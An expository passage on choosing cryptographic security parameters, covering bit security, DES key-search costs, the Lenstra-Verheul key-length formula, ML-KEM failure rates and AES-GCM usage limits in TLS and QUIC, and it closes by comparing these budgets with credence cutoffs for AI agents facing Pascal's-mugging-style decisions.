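| 2^120 | 2^-8 | 2^-16 |

An attacker who spends 2^100 steps has about 1 chance in 270 million of finding the cipher key, similar to the chance of winning the Powerball jackpot with one ticket. The chance of finding the curve key is about 1 in 72 quadrillion. The two chances become comparable only near 2^128 steps, when the attacker has tried every cipher key and Pollard's rho has had about a 39% chance of finding the curve key.

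This difference doesn't show up in bit security because the formula takes the minimum of t/s. For the curve, t/s is about 2^256/t, which is 2^156 at an effort of 2^100 and falls to 2^128 only when t reaches 2^128. The label therefore describes the attack at its most efficient, which takes more computation than anyone can carry out. Galbraith estimated that all the world's Bitcoin mining machines together would need 338 years to compute even 2^100 hashes.

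The programmer Loup Vaillant ran into this when writing a cryptography library. Daniel J. Bernstein had argued that 128-bit cipher keys might be too short for some uses, yet had designed a popular curve, Curve25519, with a security goal of 128 bits. Vaillant's *128 Bits of Security and 128 Bits of Security* explains why the two positions are consistent. Halving an attacker's effort halves the chance of finding a cipher key but quarters the chance of breaking a curve key. Having many target keys also helps an attacker against the cipher, but gives no significant advantage against the curve.

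Galbraith draws a more radical conclusion, which he calls controversial. Designers who care only about attackers with a small chance of success should leave attacks with s near 1 out of the minimum. A curve of just over 200 bits would then be enough to keep an attacker who runs 2^80 steps below a 2^-48 chance of success. This assumes that nobody finds a better attack than Pollard's rho, and a larger curve leaves some margin in case someone does. Galbraith also objects to calling public-key schemes "equivalent" to AES with a certain key size, because two schemes can offer the same security at one attack running time and very different security at another.

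Against a quantum computer, cipher keys behave more like curve keys. Fischlin and Gkoumas bound a quantum attacker's chance of finding a uniformly random λ-bit key in t steps at roughly t²/2^λ. For a 256-bit cipher key and 2^100 steps, the bound is again about 2^-56.

### Failures that computing cannot make more likely

Some attacks give the attacker only one chance, and a faster computer doesn't make success more likely. These attacks are common in multi-party computation, where several parties compute something from their private data without showing that data to one another. For example, two hospitals could use it to count the patients they have in common.

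*A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) uses separate parameters for the two kinds of risk. The computational parameter, κ, covers whatever an attacker could break by computing offline, such as the encryption, and is typically 128 or 256. The statistical security parameter, σ, covers attacks that offline computing doesn't help. It is often set to 40, which allows a failure probability of 2^-40, or about one in a trillion.

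Suppose one hospital sends a message, and the other then picks 40 random bits that determine which parts of the message to check. A cheating sender escapes detection only by guessing all 40 bits in advance, which has probability 2^-40. No amount of computing helps, because the bits don't exist until the message has arrived. A sender who guesses wrong gets caught, and the other hospital will probably refuse to continue. Even a cheater who could start again every second would need about 35,000 years to make 2^40 attempts.

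A single guess at a 40-bit encryption key has the same 2^-40 chance of being right, but the attacker can save a copy of the encrypted message and try keys on it without anyone noticing the wrong guesses. At the 2018 cloud prices used earlier, trying all 2^40 keys would cost about one dollar.

A small change to the hospitals' protocol could turn the live attempt into an offline one. To save a round of communication, the designers might compute the 40 bits from the sender's message with a public hash function. The sender could then try different messages offline until the hash produced favorable bits. This would take about 2^40 attempts, so the 2^-40 chance of success per attempt would no longer protect anyone.

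Quantum key distribution, which uses quantum physics to create a shared key, combines the two kinds of risk. The keys are not perfectly random, and the designer chooses how far their distribution may be from uniform. Fischlin and Gkoumas report that researchers usually set this distance at about 10^-10, or 2^-33. In the worst case, the whole deviation falls on one key, and an attacker who tries that key first succeeds with probability about 2^-33. More computing barely raises this chance until the attacker can try an enormous number of keys.

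Fischlin and Gkoumas argue that a distance of 10^-10 may be too large for making 256-bit AES keys. By their analysis, a distance of 2^-128 is enough for full bit security against a quantum attacker, and going below 2^-256 brings no further benefit. A smaller distance requires the procedure to discard more raw key. It discards about 2 log2(1/distance) bits, which is about 66 bits for 10^-10 and 256 bits for 2^-128.

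### Decryption failures in ML-KEM

NIST, the US government's standards institute, specifies ML-KEM in its *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024). ML-KEM lets two people agree on a secret key over a public channel and is meant to resist quantum computers. The two people can end up with different keys even if both follow the instructions and nobody interferes. The standard gives the probability of this as 2^-138.8 for ML-KEM-512, 2^-164.8 for ML-KEM-768 and 2^-174.8 for ML-KEM-1024, the three versions in order of increasing security.

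The failures come from random noise that the scheme adds for security. The sender encodes each of 256 bits as 0 or a number about halfway around a circle of 3,329 positions, and adds noise. The receiver uses a secret key to remove most of the noise and rounds to the nearer of the two values. If the remaining noise is more than about a quarter of the circle, the receiver gets that bit wrong. Designers calculate the chance of this for each bit and apply the union bound, adding the 256 chances to get an upper limit on the chance that any bit is wrong.

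For honest users, an attacker's computer can't affect this failure probability. Even after 2^60 uses of ML-KEM-768, the chance of any failure would be at most 2^-104.8. PQShield (2026) evaluated ML-KEM and considered the failure rates operationally safe. A much higher rate would be acceptable if inconvenience were the only concern.

But decryption failures can also reveal information about the receiver's secret key. Barbosa, Kannwischer and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Verified Correctness Bounds for Lattice-Based Cryptography*, note that attackers who can freely cause these failures can mount devastating attacks on schemes of this type. ML-KEM tries to prevent this by having the receiver re-encrypt the recovered message and reject the ciphertext if the result doesn't match. The security proof for this check only works if failures are rare, so the failure probability is part of the bound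 on the attacker's advantage.

Attackers can also choose which messages to send. On a mailing list for internet security standards, Bernstein objected to a statement that implementations were highly unlikely ever to encounter a failure, because attackers can use a great deal of computation to find encrypted messages that are more likely than average to fail, and then send only those. The designers of Kyber, the scheme on which ML-KEM is based, had described one way of doing this as probably the best strategy, but it turned out not to be. The published failure rates apply to messages that honest users generate at random, so they don't directly give the chance of failure for messages that an attacker has selected.

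The rates for honest users also depend on an assumption about rounding. ML-KEM rounds numbers to shorten its messages, and the calculation treats the rounding errors as coming from uniformly random values. Barbosa and colleagues used proof-checking software to confirm the calculation under that assumption. When they instead assumed that the mathematical problem behind ML-KEM is hard, they could prove bounds of only 2^-80 for ML-KEM-768 and 2^-95 for ML-KEM-1024. They stress that they don't believe the published figures are wrong. For FrodoKEM, a more conservative scheme, they proved bounds between 2^-138 and 2^-252 without the rounding assumption.

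A proved bound of 2^-80 is still small enough for honest users, who would have at most a 2^-30 chance of seeing any failure in 2^50 exchanges. It is less reassuring against an attacker who can search offline.

The difference between live and offline attempts matters for an AI agent too. A mugger who meets an unfamiliar agent once has to pick a story without testing it, but one with a copy of the agent can try millions of stories in private and then use the most persuasive. Rehearsal doesn't make any of the promises more likely to be true, but it could help the mugger find one to which the agent assigns a credence above ε.

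## Choosing the number from the attacker's budget

Designers of a good cipher make its keys long enough that no attacker they worry about can afford to try them all. To choose the length, they estimate who might attack, what the attacker could spend, how long the secret has to last and how quickly computing gets cheaper, then add a margin.

### The 56-bit DES key

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977, has 2^56 possible keys, about 72 quadrillion. An attacker who tries them in turn will on average succeed about halfway through. Lenstra and Verheul (2001), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, knew of no published method that breaks a DES-encrypted message substantially faster than this. The security of DES therefore depended on the price of about 2^55 trials.

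When the standard was new, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in 12 hours on average by testing about 830 billion keys per second. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies built one for two decades, but the price kept falling. The figures below come from Lenstra and Verheul and from Smart and Thomé's *History of Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2021).

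| Year | Machine | Cost | Time to find a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Diffie and Hellman's proposal | $20 million | 12 hours |
| 1980 | a corrected version of the proposal | $50 million | 2 days |
| 1993 | a detailed design by Michael Wiener | $1 million | 3.5 hours |
| 1998 | Deep Crack, built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation | $200,000 | 22 hours |
| 2006 | COPACOBANA, built by university researchers | $10,000 | 6.4 days |

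Deep Crack cost a hundredth of what Diffie and Hellman had estimated 21 years earlier. (Lenstra and Verheul give lower figures for its cost and speed, $130,000 and 112 hours per key.)

Lenstra and Verheul checked whether anyone could have predicted this decline. They started from the 1980 estimate and assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months. This predicts that a $1 million machine would need about 6 hours in 1993, close to Wiener's 3.5, and that a $130,000 machine would need 4.6 hours in 1998. By their figures, the real 1998 machine was 24 times slower than predicted, which they attributed to the project's small scale. That error is small when measured in key length, because a factor of 24 corresponds to less than five bits.

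The estimates also depended on who was attacking. Lenstra and Verheul thought a $50 million machine was no serious threat to ordinary businesses in 1980, but that certain organisations could easily have afforded one. They also tell a story about Wiener presenting the 1993 design at a conference, where someone offered him a similar, five-year-old machine for 85% of the price.

### From a budget to a key length

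In 1996, Matt Blaze, Diffie, Wiener and four other cryptographers worked out minimum key lengths for commercial use by listing possible attackers, from a lone hacker with a few hundred dollars to an intelligence agency with $300 million. For each attacker, they calculated how quickly the hardware they could afford would search through keys of various lengths. They concluded that resisting the intelligence agency required keys of about 75 bits, and recommended 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. If computing power doubles every 18 months, 20 years of progress accounts for about 13 of the 15 extra bits.

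Lenstra and Verheul turned this kind of reasoning into a formula with four inputs: how long the information needs protection, how large a margin the user wants, how attackers' computing resources will grow, and how much attack methods will improve.

The margin was the hardest to define. Lenstra and Verheul asked users to name the last year in which they were willing to trust DES. Companies had already made that decision, so they could answer without thinking about 2^-40 or any other probability. The answer also covers attackers who search only a small part of the key space and hope to get lucky, since anyone who trusted DES had accepted that risk too. Lenstra and Verheul rejected another option, requiring that breaking a key be a million times harder than the largest break so far, because the factor is arbitrary and because they doubted that published attacks represent the best anyone can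 do.

For a cipher as fast as DES, the recommended key length for year y is

56 + (y − s) × (12/m + 1/b) bits,

where

- s is the last year in which the user trusted DES,
- m is the number of months it takes for the computing power per dollar to double,
- b is the number of years it takes for attackers' budgets to double.

The default values are s = 1982, m = 18 and b = 10. With these values, cheaper computing adds two-thirds of a bit to the required key length each year and growing budgets add a tenth, for a total of about 0.77 bits. For 2026, the formula gives 56 + 44 × 0.767 = 89.7, which rounds up to 90 bits. Lenstra and Verheul estimate that hardware that could find such a key in one day would cost at least $841 million in 2026.

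People can disagree about s without changing the answer very much. A company that trusted DES until 1995 would subtract 13 years' worth of growth, or about 10 bits, so its recommended key length for 2005 would be 64 bits instead of 74.

The formula has no term for better attacks on ciphers. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that if someone found an attack faster than trying every key, users would switch to another cipher. For RSA, a public-key scheme that an attacker can break by factoring a large number, they assumed that better factoring methods would halve the work every 18 months. They acknowledge that a new algorithm could make any of these estimates useless. They also left out quantum computers.

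### Pricing an attack in rented computers

Kleinjung, Lenstra and colleagues (2012), in *Using the Cloud to Determine Key Strengths*, proposed estimating the cost of an attack from the price of cloud computing rather than from special-purpose machines, whose designs often exist only on paper. They ran a tiny but representative part of each attack on Amazon's rented computers, used its speed to work out how much computing the whole attack would take, and multiplied that by the rental price. The rental price already includes hardware, electricity, cooling and maintenance, and anyone can repeat the measurement when prices change.

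Finding a DES key would take 51 years on a single unit of Amazon's computing capacity, roughly one processor core from 2007. Because a key search divides easily among many computers, a customer could rent thousands and finish quickly. At 2012 prices, Kleinjung and colleagues estimated that finding one DES key as fast as possible would cost $14,790. Spreading the work over three years would reduce the cost to $5,865. Finding a 128-bit AES key would cost about $10^26, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output.

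These figures are based on the assumption that Amazon could supply any amount of computing without raising its prices, which is false for an attack on AES. They also overstate the cost for a serious attacker. Kleinjung and colleagues estimated that owning the computers would cost at most half as much as renting them. Special-purpose hardware can be far cheaper per key once someone has designed and built it.

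The cloud figures can also test the assumption that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months. Smart and Thomé report that the price of a quick DES search fell from $14,700 in 2012 to $4,500 in 2018, purely because Amazon lowered its prices. Computing power per dollar therefore grew by a factor of 3.3 in six years, doubling about every three and a half years. Doubling every 18 months would have given a factor of 16. One company's prices are weak evidence about computing in general, but if they are typical, keys chosen by the formula are somewhat longer than they needed to be.

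### What a trillion dollars buys

Rosulek's price of 2^-48 dollars per processor cycle comes from the same kind of calculation. In October 2018, Amazon rented out a suitable 2.5 GHz processor for 4.4 cents an hour if the customer paid for three years upfront. The processor runs about 2^43 cycles an hour, so each cycle cost a little over 2^-48 dollars.

Suppose an attacker has a trillion dollars, or about 2^40. This buys

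2^40 × 2^48 = 2^88 cycles.

Even if the attacker could test one key per cycle, the chance of finding a particular 128-bit key would be 2^88/2^128 = 2^-40, or about one in a trillion.

One key per cycle is too generous for an ordinary processor. If each guess takes 256 cycles, as assumed earlier, the attacker can test only 2^80 keys. But Rosulek warns that a government could build special-purpose hardware that is much cheaper to run. Lenstra and Verheul estimated that such hardware made DES trials about 2,600 times cheaper than PCs did, though they advise taking this number "with a large grain of salt". A factor of 2,600 is about 2^11, so the same budget would test about 2^91 keys, with a 2^-37 chance of finding the right one.

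Graphics cards give a more recent price. According to *Verifiable brute force strength*, an online collection of search speeds, an RTX 4090 cost $1,500 in 2022 and could test 288.5 billion passwords per second against a particularly fast hash function. A trillion dollars would buy 667 million cards. If each could test cipher keys at the same rate, they would test about 2^92 keys in a year, with a 2^-36 chance of finding the right one. This ignores the cost of electricity, and nobody could buy that many cards. If hardware has become ten times cheaper since 2022, the chance rises to about 2^-32.

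Another way to estimate an attacker's budget is to look at the hardware people have already built. Bitcoin miners earn money by computing huge numbers of hashes to find ones with a special form, using chips designed only for that task. In January 2025, the network was computing about 7.9 × 10^20 hashes per second, or 2^94.3 per year. If it could test AES keys at the same rate, it would find a particular 128-bit key within a year with probability 2^-33.7, about 1 in 14 billion. The yearly count had been doubling roughly every 22 months since 2020. If that trend continued, the count would reach about 2^95 by the end of 2026, and the probability would rise to about 2^-33.

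| Attacker's effort | Keys tested | Chance of finding a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion at the 2018 cloud price, one key per cycle | 2^88 | 2^-40 |
| The same, with 256 cycles per key and special-purpose hardware | 2^91 | 2^-37 |
| $1 trillion of graphics cards at the 2022 price, running for a year | 2^92 | 2^-36 |
| The Bitcoin network for a year, at its January 2025 rate | 2^94 | 2^-34 |

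The estimates come from different hardware and different years but span only six or seven bits. All of them concern a search for one particular key. An attacker who needs only any one of many keys has a better chance.

Bitcoin also shows how quickly a budget can grow when there is money to be made. The network computed about 2^40 hashes per year at its January 2009 rate and 2^78 at its January 2014 rate. That is 38 doublings in five years, while Lenstra and Verheul's defaults allow for about four. Most of this growth came from a tiny project becoming a large one, and the rate has since slowed to much closer to Lenstra and Verheul's. Still, a forecast based on the first year's miners would have been too low by a factor of billions.

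### A key length, step by step

As an example using Rosulek's price, suppose that in 2018 a company wanted to encrypt records that had to stay secret until 2038.

1. **The attacker.** The company is worried about someone with a billion dollars, or about 2^30.
2. **Trials in 2018.** With 256 cycles per guess and the 2^11 discount for special-purpose hardware, one trial costs 2^-48 × 2^8 / 2^11 = 2^-51 dollars. The attacker can afford 2^30 × 2^51 = 2^81 trials.
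3. **Twenty years of progress.** The attacker can save a copy of the encrypted records and wait for computers to improve. At one doubling every 18 months, cheaper computing adds 13.3 bits. A budget that doubles every ten years adds 2 more, so by 2038 the attacker can afford about 2^96 trials.
4. **The margin.** The company wants the chance of a break to be at most one in a million, so δ is about 2^-20. This adds 20 bits, for a total of 116.3.
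5. **Rounding.** The key needs 117 bits, and the next standard size is 128.

Most of these inputs are guesses, but changing one usually has a modest effect. If computing gets cheaper at the rate of Amazon's price cuts, the third step adds about 8 fewer bits and the answer is 109 bits. If the attacker has a trillion dollars instead of a billion, the answer is 127 bits. The company would use a 128-bit key in either case. Only a much stricter margin would change its decision. With δ = 2^-40, the answer is 137 bits, and the company would need one of the longer AES keys.

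### Official security levels

Most designers follow official recommendations instead of doing this calculation themselves. NIST, for example, groups algorithms by security strength in bits and sets dates after which US government agencies may no longer use the weaker ones to protect new data.

The 80-bit level is already obsolete. NIST discouraged its use from 2011 and disallowed it from 2014, according to a copy of the timetable in *NIST Security Strength Time Frames* (2012). Lenstra and Verheul's formula happens to give almost the same date, with its recommendation passing 80 bits during 2013. At its January 2025 rate, the Bitcoin network computes 2^80 hashes in about 26 minutes.

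The current minimum is 112 bits, which NIST had long planned to raise to 128 bits on January 1, 2031. Barker and Roginsky (2024), in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, a draft NIST guideline, keep this date for ciphers and hash functions. For older public-key schemes such as RSA, they propose only to discourage the 112-bit level after 2030. Quantum-resistant schemes will have to replace these anyway, and Barker and Roginsky would rather have organisations switch once than twice. They see no imminent danger to the 112-bit level. Regenscheid (2026), in a March presentation on NIST's plans, lists a proposal to disallow the quantum-vulnerable public-key schemes at any key length after 2035.

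| Security strength | Status for protecting new US government data | Time for the Bitcoin network to make that many trials |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | disallowed since 2014 | 26 minutes |
| 112 bits | current minimum; ends after 2030 for ciphers and hash functions | 210,000 years |
| 128 bits | approved, with no end date for ciphers | 14 billion years |
| 256 bits | approved, with no end date for ciphers | 5 × 10^48 years |

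NIST's main guide to choosing keys is Special Publication 800-57. The draft of its sixth revision, *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), removes the timetable and refers readers to the separate guideline on transitions. It also adds five categories of strength, because better attacks and the prospect of quantum computers have made a single number of operations less meaningful. Each category is defined by what the attacker presumably lacks the resources to do. Category 1, for instance, means security against an attacker who lacks the resources to search for a 128-bit AES key, and category 5 means the same for a 256-bit key. A designer can use these categories without estimating an attacker's budget in dollars.

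The designer still has to decide how long the data must stay secret. Barker and Barker give the example of an algorithm that should remain secure until the end of 2050. If data must stay secret for ten years, an organisation should stop encrypting it with that algorithm at the end of 2040. They warn against underestimating how long secrecy will be needed, since data often stays sensitive far longer than expected.

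### Why designers can overshoot

Lenstra and Verheul's formula gives a recommended key length of 90 bits for 2026, while the usual minimum for a new cipher is 128. The extra 38 bits make a search take about 270 billion times as much computation. By the same formula, a 128-bit key would be long enough until about 2075.

Designers can choose such a large margin because each added key bit doubles the attacker's work but hardly affects the honest user. AES-128 puts each block of data through 10 rounds of scrambling, and AES-256 uses 14. The longer key therefore requires about 40% more computing from the user, but makes trying every key 2^128 times harder. Thermodynamics sets a minimum of about 3 × 10^-21 joules for erasing one bit of information at room temperature. An ordinary computer that erased just one bit for each possible 256-bit key would therefore need far more energy than the Sun will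 emit in its lifetime.

Some public-key schemes need a larger increase in key length for the same gain in security. By Barker and Barker's figures, RSA needs a 3,072-bit key for 128-bit strength and a 15,360-bit key for 256-bit strength, so each extra bit of security takes about 96 extra bits of key. Longer RSA keys are slower to use and need more memory and bandwidth. An elliptic-curve key needs only two more bits for each extra bit of security.

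Another reason to overshoot at the beginning is that changing a system already in use can be expensive, because an organisation may have to replace software, hardware and procedures all at once. Barker and Barker therefore recommend starting with the strongest algorithm and key size appropriate to the application.

A designer who can use more bits than necessary doesn't need to find the exact point at which an attack becomes affordable. Suppose one expert thinks 90 bits are enough and another thinks the attacker is a billion times richer. The second expert wants 120 bits, so both can accept AES-128 without resolving their disagreement.

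The designer of an AI agent would find it harder to settle a dispute about the credence cutoff ε. If one expert favours 10^-12 and another 10^-15, choosing the lower number doesn't satisfy both. The agent would then consider more dangers that are unlikely but real, as well as muggers whose promises it finds a thousand times less believable. A higher cutoff would exclude more of both.

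## Counting attempts, targets and users

A bound on the chance of one event is little help in judging a system's safety until someone has counted the events. A widely used encryption system has an enormous number of keys and messages, and an attacker may be content to break any one of them.

### Guessing a tag

Many encryption schemes attach a tag to each message to reveal tampering, as CBC-MAC does. An attacker without the key can send a made-up message with a random tag and hope the receiver accepts it. If the tag has 128 bits and the scheme is ideal, one try succeeds with probability 2^-128. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of v tries succeeds is at most v/2^128. For 2^40 tries, about a trillion, this bound is 2^-88. With a 64-bit tag, the bound would be 2^-24, or about 1 in 17 million.

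Real schemes do slightly worse. In AES-GCM, a very common way to encrypt and tag messages with AES, the bound also grows with message length. For messages of 2^10 blocks, it is about 2^-77 after 2^40 tries.

The union bound limits the chance of at least one success, but not the number of successes. Bernstein (2015), in *Break a dozen secret keys, get a million more for free*, criticises a draft standard for UMAC, a tagging scheme in which each forgery attempt succeeds with probability 1/2^60. According to the draft, an attacker who made 2^60 attempts would probably get one right. Bernstein replied that the attacker would probably get at least 2^58 right, because a few lucky forgeries typically reveal enough secret information to forge messages at will. A designer therefore has to make even the first forgery infeasible.

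### One guess against many keys

Suppose that 2^40 people each encrypt the same standard greeting with their own 128-bit AES key. An attacker collects the results, encrypts the greeting under one guessed key after another, and checks whether each result is in the collection. A guess matches any particular person's key with probability 2^-128, so it matches somebody's with probability of about

2^40 × 2^-128 = 2^-88.

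The attacker can expect to find a key after about 2^88 guesses. At one key per processor cycle, the earlier trillion-dollar budget buys that many guesses. An attacker who spent it would have only a 2^-40 chance of finding one particular key, but would probably find one of these.

Bernstein calls this a batch attack and thinks that NIST overlooked it. NIST stopped allowing 160-bit elliptic-curve keys after 2010, because about 2^80 steps break one. With the same effort, an attacker can find one key in a batch of 2^48 AES-128 keys, yet NIST continued to recommend AES-128. In NIST's defence, the owner of any one of those keys is at no greater risk because the others exist. The batch matters to someone responsible for all the keys, or to an attacker who will accept any of them.

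More targets don't help an attacker find the first elliptic-curve key, because the attacker can already make as many targets as needed from one. Given the public point Q = aP, the attacker picks a random number r and computes Q + rP. Anyone who finds the secret number behind the new point can subtract r to get a. Pollard's rho already benefits from this. Later keys take less work than the first, so finding 2^40 keys takes only about 2^20 times as long as finding one.

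Bernstein compares the two cases for a batch of 2^20 keys, using short keys that both offer "80 bits of security".

| Attacker's effort | Average number of 80-bit cipher keys found | Average number of 160-bit curve keys found |
|---|---|---|
| 2^50 | 2^-10 | 2^-60 |
| 2^60 | 1 | 2^-40 |
| 2^70 | 2^10 | 2^-20 |
| 2^80 | 2^20 (all) | 1 |
| 2^90 | all | 2^20 (all) |

The last column also shows why it is risky to compare the value of one key with the work needed to break one key. Breaking a single 160-bit curve key takes 2^80 steps, but breaking a million takes 2^90, or only 2^70 each. The Logjam attack of 2015 also shared work across targets, in this case against an older type of public-key scheme. Many web servers used the same 512-bit prime, and after one long computation for that prime, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute. They estimated that an attacker could compromise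 connections to over 7% of the top million secure websites.

For ciphers, designers can compensate for multiple targets by lengthening the key by the base-2 logarithm of the number of targets, in bits. With 2^40 targets, a 168-bit key gives the same protection as a 128-bit key with one target. The next standard AES key sizes above 128 bits are 192 and 256 bits. Designers can also make the targets harder to attack together. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, mixes a secret random value into the number that accompanies each message, so two users who send the same greeting no longer encrypt it in the same way.

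### The birthday effect

Sometimes the events to count are pairs. A group of 23 people contains 253 pairs, and each pair shares a birthday with probability 1/365. By the union bound, the chance that some pair matches is at most 253/365, or 69%. The actual chance is about 51%, still far higher than most people expect.

In general, n random choices from N possibilities make about n²/2 pairs, so the chance of a repeat is at most about

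n²/(2N).

Repeats therefore become likely once n is around the square root of N. For 128-bit blocks, that means about 2^64 blocks instead of 2^128. Pollard's rho relies on the same effect.

People easily confuse the chance that a given pair of samples matches with the number of samples that makes a repeat likely. *Using TLS to Secure QUIC* (2021), the IETF's security standard for the internet protocol QUIC, gives the odds that two 128-bit samples are identical as one in 2^64. The odds for any particular pair are one in 2^128, and it takes roughly 2^64 samples before some pair is likely to match.

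The birthday effect limits how much data a user can safely encrypt with AES-GCM under one key. AES-GCM feeds a counter into AES and combines the resulting blocks with the message. Under one key, AES never turns two different counter values into the same block, whereas random blocks would start to repeat after about 2^64. An attacker who suspects what a message says can work out which blocks would have produced the encrypted version. A guess that implies a repeated block must be wrong. After N blocks, this gives the attacker an advantage of at most about N²/2^129. At N = 2^32 the bound is a negligible 2^-65, but at N = 2^60 it is 2^-9.

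### Limits in TLS and QUIC

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the standards for TLS and QUIC, has turned this bound into rules for when the two ends of a connection must switch to new keys. Both protocols let them do this partway through the connection.

TLS sends data in records of up to 2^14 bytes, or 2^10 AES blocks. Luykx and Paterson, in *Limits on Authenticated Encryption Use in TLS*, calculated the limit for AES-GCM. After q records of l blocks each, the attacker's advantage in learning something about the messages is at most

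(q(l + 1) + 1)²/2^129.

This stays below 2^-60 only if the number of blocks, q(l + 1), is at most about 2^34.5, since (2^34.5)² is 2^69. At 2^10 blocks per record, that is 2^24.5 full-size records, or about 24 million, which hold 390 gigabytes. The advantage grows with the square of the data, so relaxing the target to 2^-40, a factor of a million, would allow only about a thousand times as much data.

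Luykx and Paterson calculated the chance of a forgery separately and got 2^-57, allowing for 2^60 attempts. The two bounds add up to slightly more than 2^-57, and the TLS standard gives about 2^-57 as its safety margin. They allowed for 2^60 attempts to cover a related protocol that tolerates failed messages. TLS itself closes the connection after one failure, and the same formula gives about 2^-117 for a single attempt.

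The original TLS 1.3 standard, RFC 8446, only recommended changing keys before the limit, which it put at 2^24.5 records "on a given connection" (quoted in Stuckenbrock, *Limits on Key Usage*). RFC 9846 replaced it in July 2026 (RFC Editor, *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, 2026). Under the new IETF standard, programs must change keys or close the connection, and the limit applies to each set of keys. Receivers should not enforce the limit, however, because later analyses may change the number.

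For QUIC, the target is 2^-57 and the formula, from a newer analysis, is

2(ql)²/2^128.

This comes to 2^-57 when ql, the total number of blocks, is 2^35. The largest QUIC packets have 2^12 blocks, so a sender using them must change keys after at most 2^23 packets, or about 8 million. A sender who keeps packets to 2^7 blocks may send 2^28 packets before changing keys. Either way, the total is 2^35 blocks, or 550 gigabytes.

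QUIC also needs a limit on forgery attempts, because the receiver ignores packets with a wrong tag and keeps the connection open. With AES-GCM, the receiver must close the connection once more than 2^52 packets have failed across all the connection's keys. If the count restarted with each new key, an attacker could get another 2^52 tries by waiting for a key change.

*Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms* (Günther, 2026) collects the formulas for several schemes of this type. It is a draft from the Crypto Forum Research Group, part of the IETF's research counterpart, and each application chooses its own target. One worked example uses a target of 2^-50 and packets of at most 2^7 blocks. At that target, the TLS formula allows 2^39.5 blocks, or 2^32.5 packets.

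| Rule for AES-GCM | Target for confidentiality | Limit per key | Data at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | 2^-60 | 2^24.5 full-size records | 390 GB |
| QUIC | 2^-57 | 2^23 packets of the largest size | 550 GB |
| Günther's example | 2^-50 | 2^32.5 packets of 2^7 blocks | 12 TB |

None of these targets includes the chance that an attacker finds the AES key by trying keys offline. Günther points out that 2^80 trials against a 128-bit key succeed with probability 2^-48, which is more than 2^-50. The trillion-dollar attacker's 2^-40 chance is about 130,000 times larger than the 2^-57 margin in TLS. If such an attacker is a serious concern, changing the AES key every 390 gigabytes does little to reduce the overall risk, and a longer key would reduce it much more.

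### Budgeting a total

In general, a designer can apply these rules by choosing the largest acceptable probability, P, that anything goes wrong during the system's lifetime, then listing the ways it could go wrong and giving each a share of P. If the probability of each failure stays within its share, the union bound keeps the total probability of failure at or below P.

Günther applies this to a scheme with 64-bit tags. Half of the 2^-50 goes to tag guessing and the other half to repeated blocks. The tag-guessing half, 2^-51, allows 2^13 forgery attempts, because 2^13/2^64 = 2^-51. A receiver using this scheme can therefore tolerate only about 8,000 bad packets.

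Under a budget, relabelling one event as many changes nothing. If an event A consists of n smaller events that can't happen together, then

Pr(A) = Pr(A_1) + Pr(A_2) + … + Pr(A_n),

so the parts use up exactly as much of the budget as A did. If the parts overlap, adding them overstates the risk, which is an error in the safe direction. The QUIC limit has the same property, since cutting the data into smaller packets leaves the total number of blocks unchanged.

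Changing keys is different from relabelling because it really lowers the risk. Blocks encrypted under different keys no longer form pairs that matter. If a user divides N blocks equally among k keys, the bound falls from N²/2^129 to

k × (N/k)²/2^129 = N²/(k × 2^129).

But if every key is used up to its limit, the bounds for the keys add up again. A QUIC sender who used 1,000 keys this way would have a combined bound of about 2^-47, well above the target of 2^-57. Günther therefore gives separate limits for systems with many keys. In an example where each key protects about a million messages, all the keys together may protect 2^42 messages before the bound reaches 2^-50.

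A budget can cover a system with no planned end. The designer can allow P/2 for the first year, P/4 for the second, P/8 for the third and so on, and the total will never exceed P.

### Cutoffs and the description of outcomes

A credence cutoff, ε, has no such total. Suppose an agent with ε = 10^-12 believes that a certain dam has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing this year. That is above the cutoff, so the agent takes the danger into account. But the agent could also treat failure in each of the year's 8,760 hours as a separate outcome. If all hours are equally risky, each outcome has a probability of about 10^-13, and an agent that applies the cutoff to each one will ignore them all, even though the dam is just as likely to fail as before.

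Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls cutoffs of this kind "inescapably partition-sensitive", meaning that the agent's choices depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. (Barrington's other objections don't depend on the division.) The problem is most severe for continuous quantities. *Strong longtermism is subject to worries about fanaticism*, an essay that defends cutoffs, gives the example of a payoff drawn at random from the numbers between 0 and 1. Each exact number has probability zero, so a naive cutoff would discard every possible result.

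A budget fixes the most obvious part of this problem, which is that an agent could ignore a large risk by dividing it into small enough pieces. If ε limits the total probability that the agent may ignore, the risks from the 8,760 hours still add up to one in a billion, and the agent can't ignore all of them.

The agent still has to decide which outcomes to ignore. With a budget of 10^-12, it could drop any eight of the hours. A rule that drops the least likely outcomes first would bring back the original problem, because splitting an outcome makes its parts less likely, so the agent would drop them sooner.

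Pruss (2022) avoids this with a rule based on how good or bad the outcomes are. The agent replaces the most extreme values, which together have only a tiny probability, with less extreme ones. In a lottery with a million equally likely prizes, from $1 to $1 million, a cutoff of 1 in 100,000 applied to each prize would eliminate every prize. Trimming the top 1 in 100,000 only reduces the ten largest prizes to $999,990, which hardly affects the lottery's value. Dividing an outcome into more detailed ones makes no difference, because each part has the same value as the whole. The rule also works on Bostrom's mugger, because Pascal's credence in receiving the promised 10^18 happy days is only 10^-16, so trimming replaces them with a less extreme value.

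This is probably the best version of the budgeting reply, but it requires the agent to have probabilities and values for everything that might happen. A protocol designer can work from a much shorter list. An attacker on TLS can observe encrypted messages, send forgeries and compute offline, and there is a formula for each. The list can be incomplete, but designers can agree on what belongs in it. There is no agreed list of events to sum over for an agent choosing in the open world. Different modellers will include different possibilities and assign them different credences, so which outcomes the agent trims may depend on who built its model.

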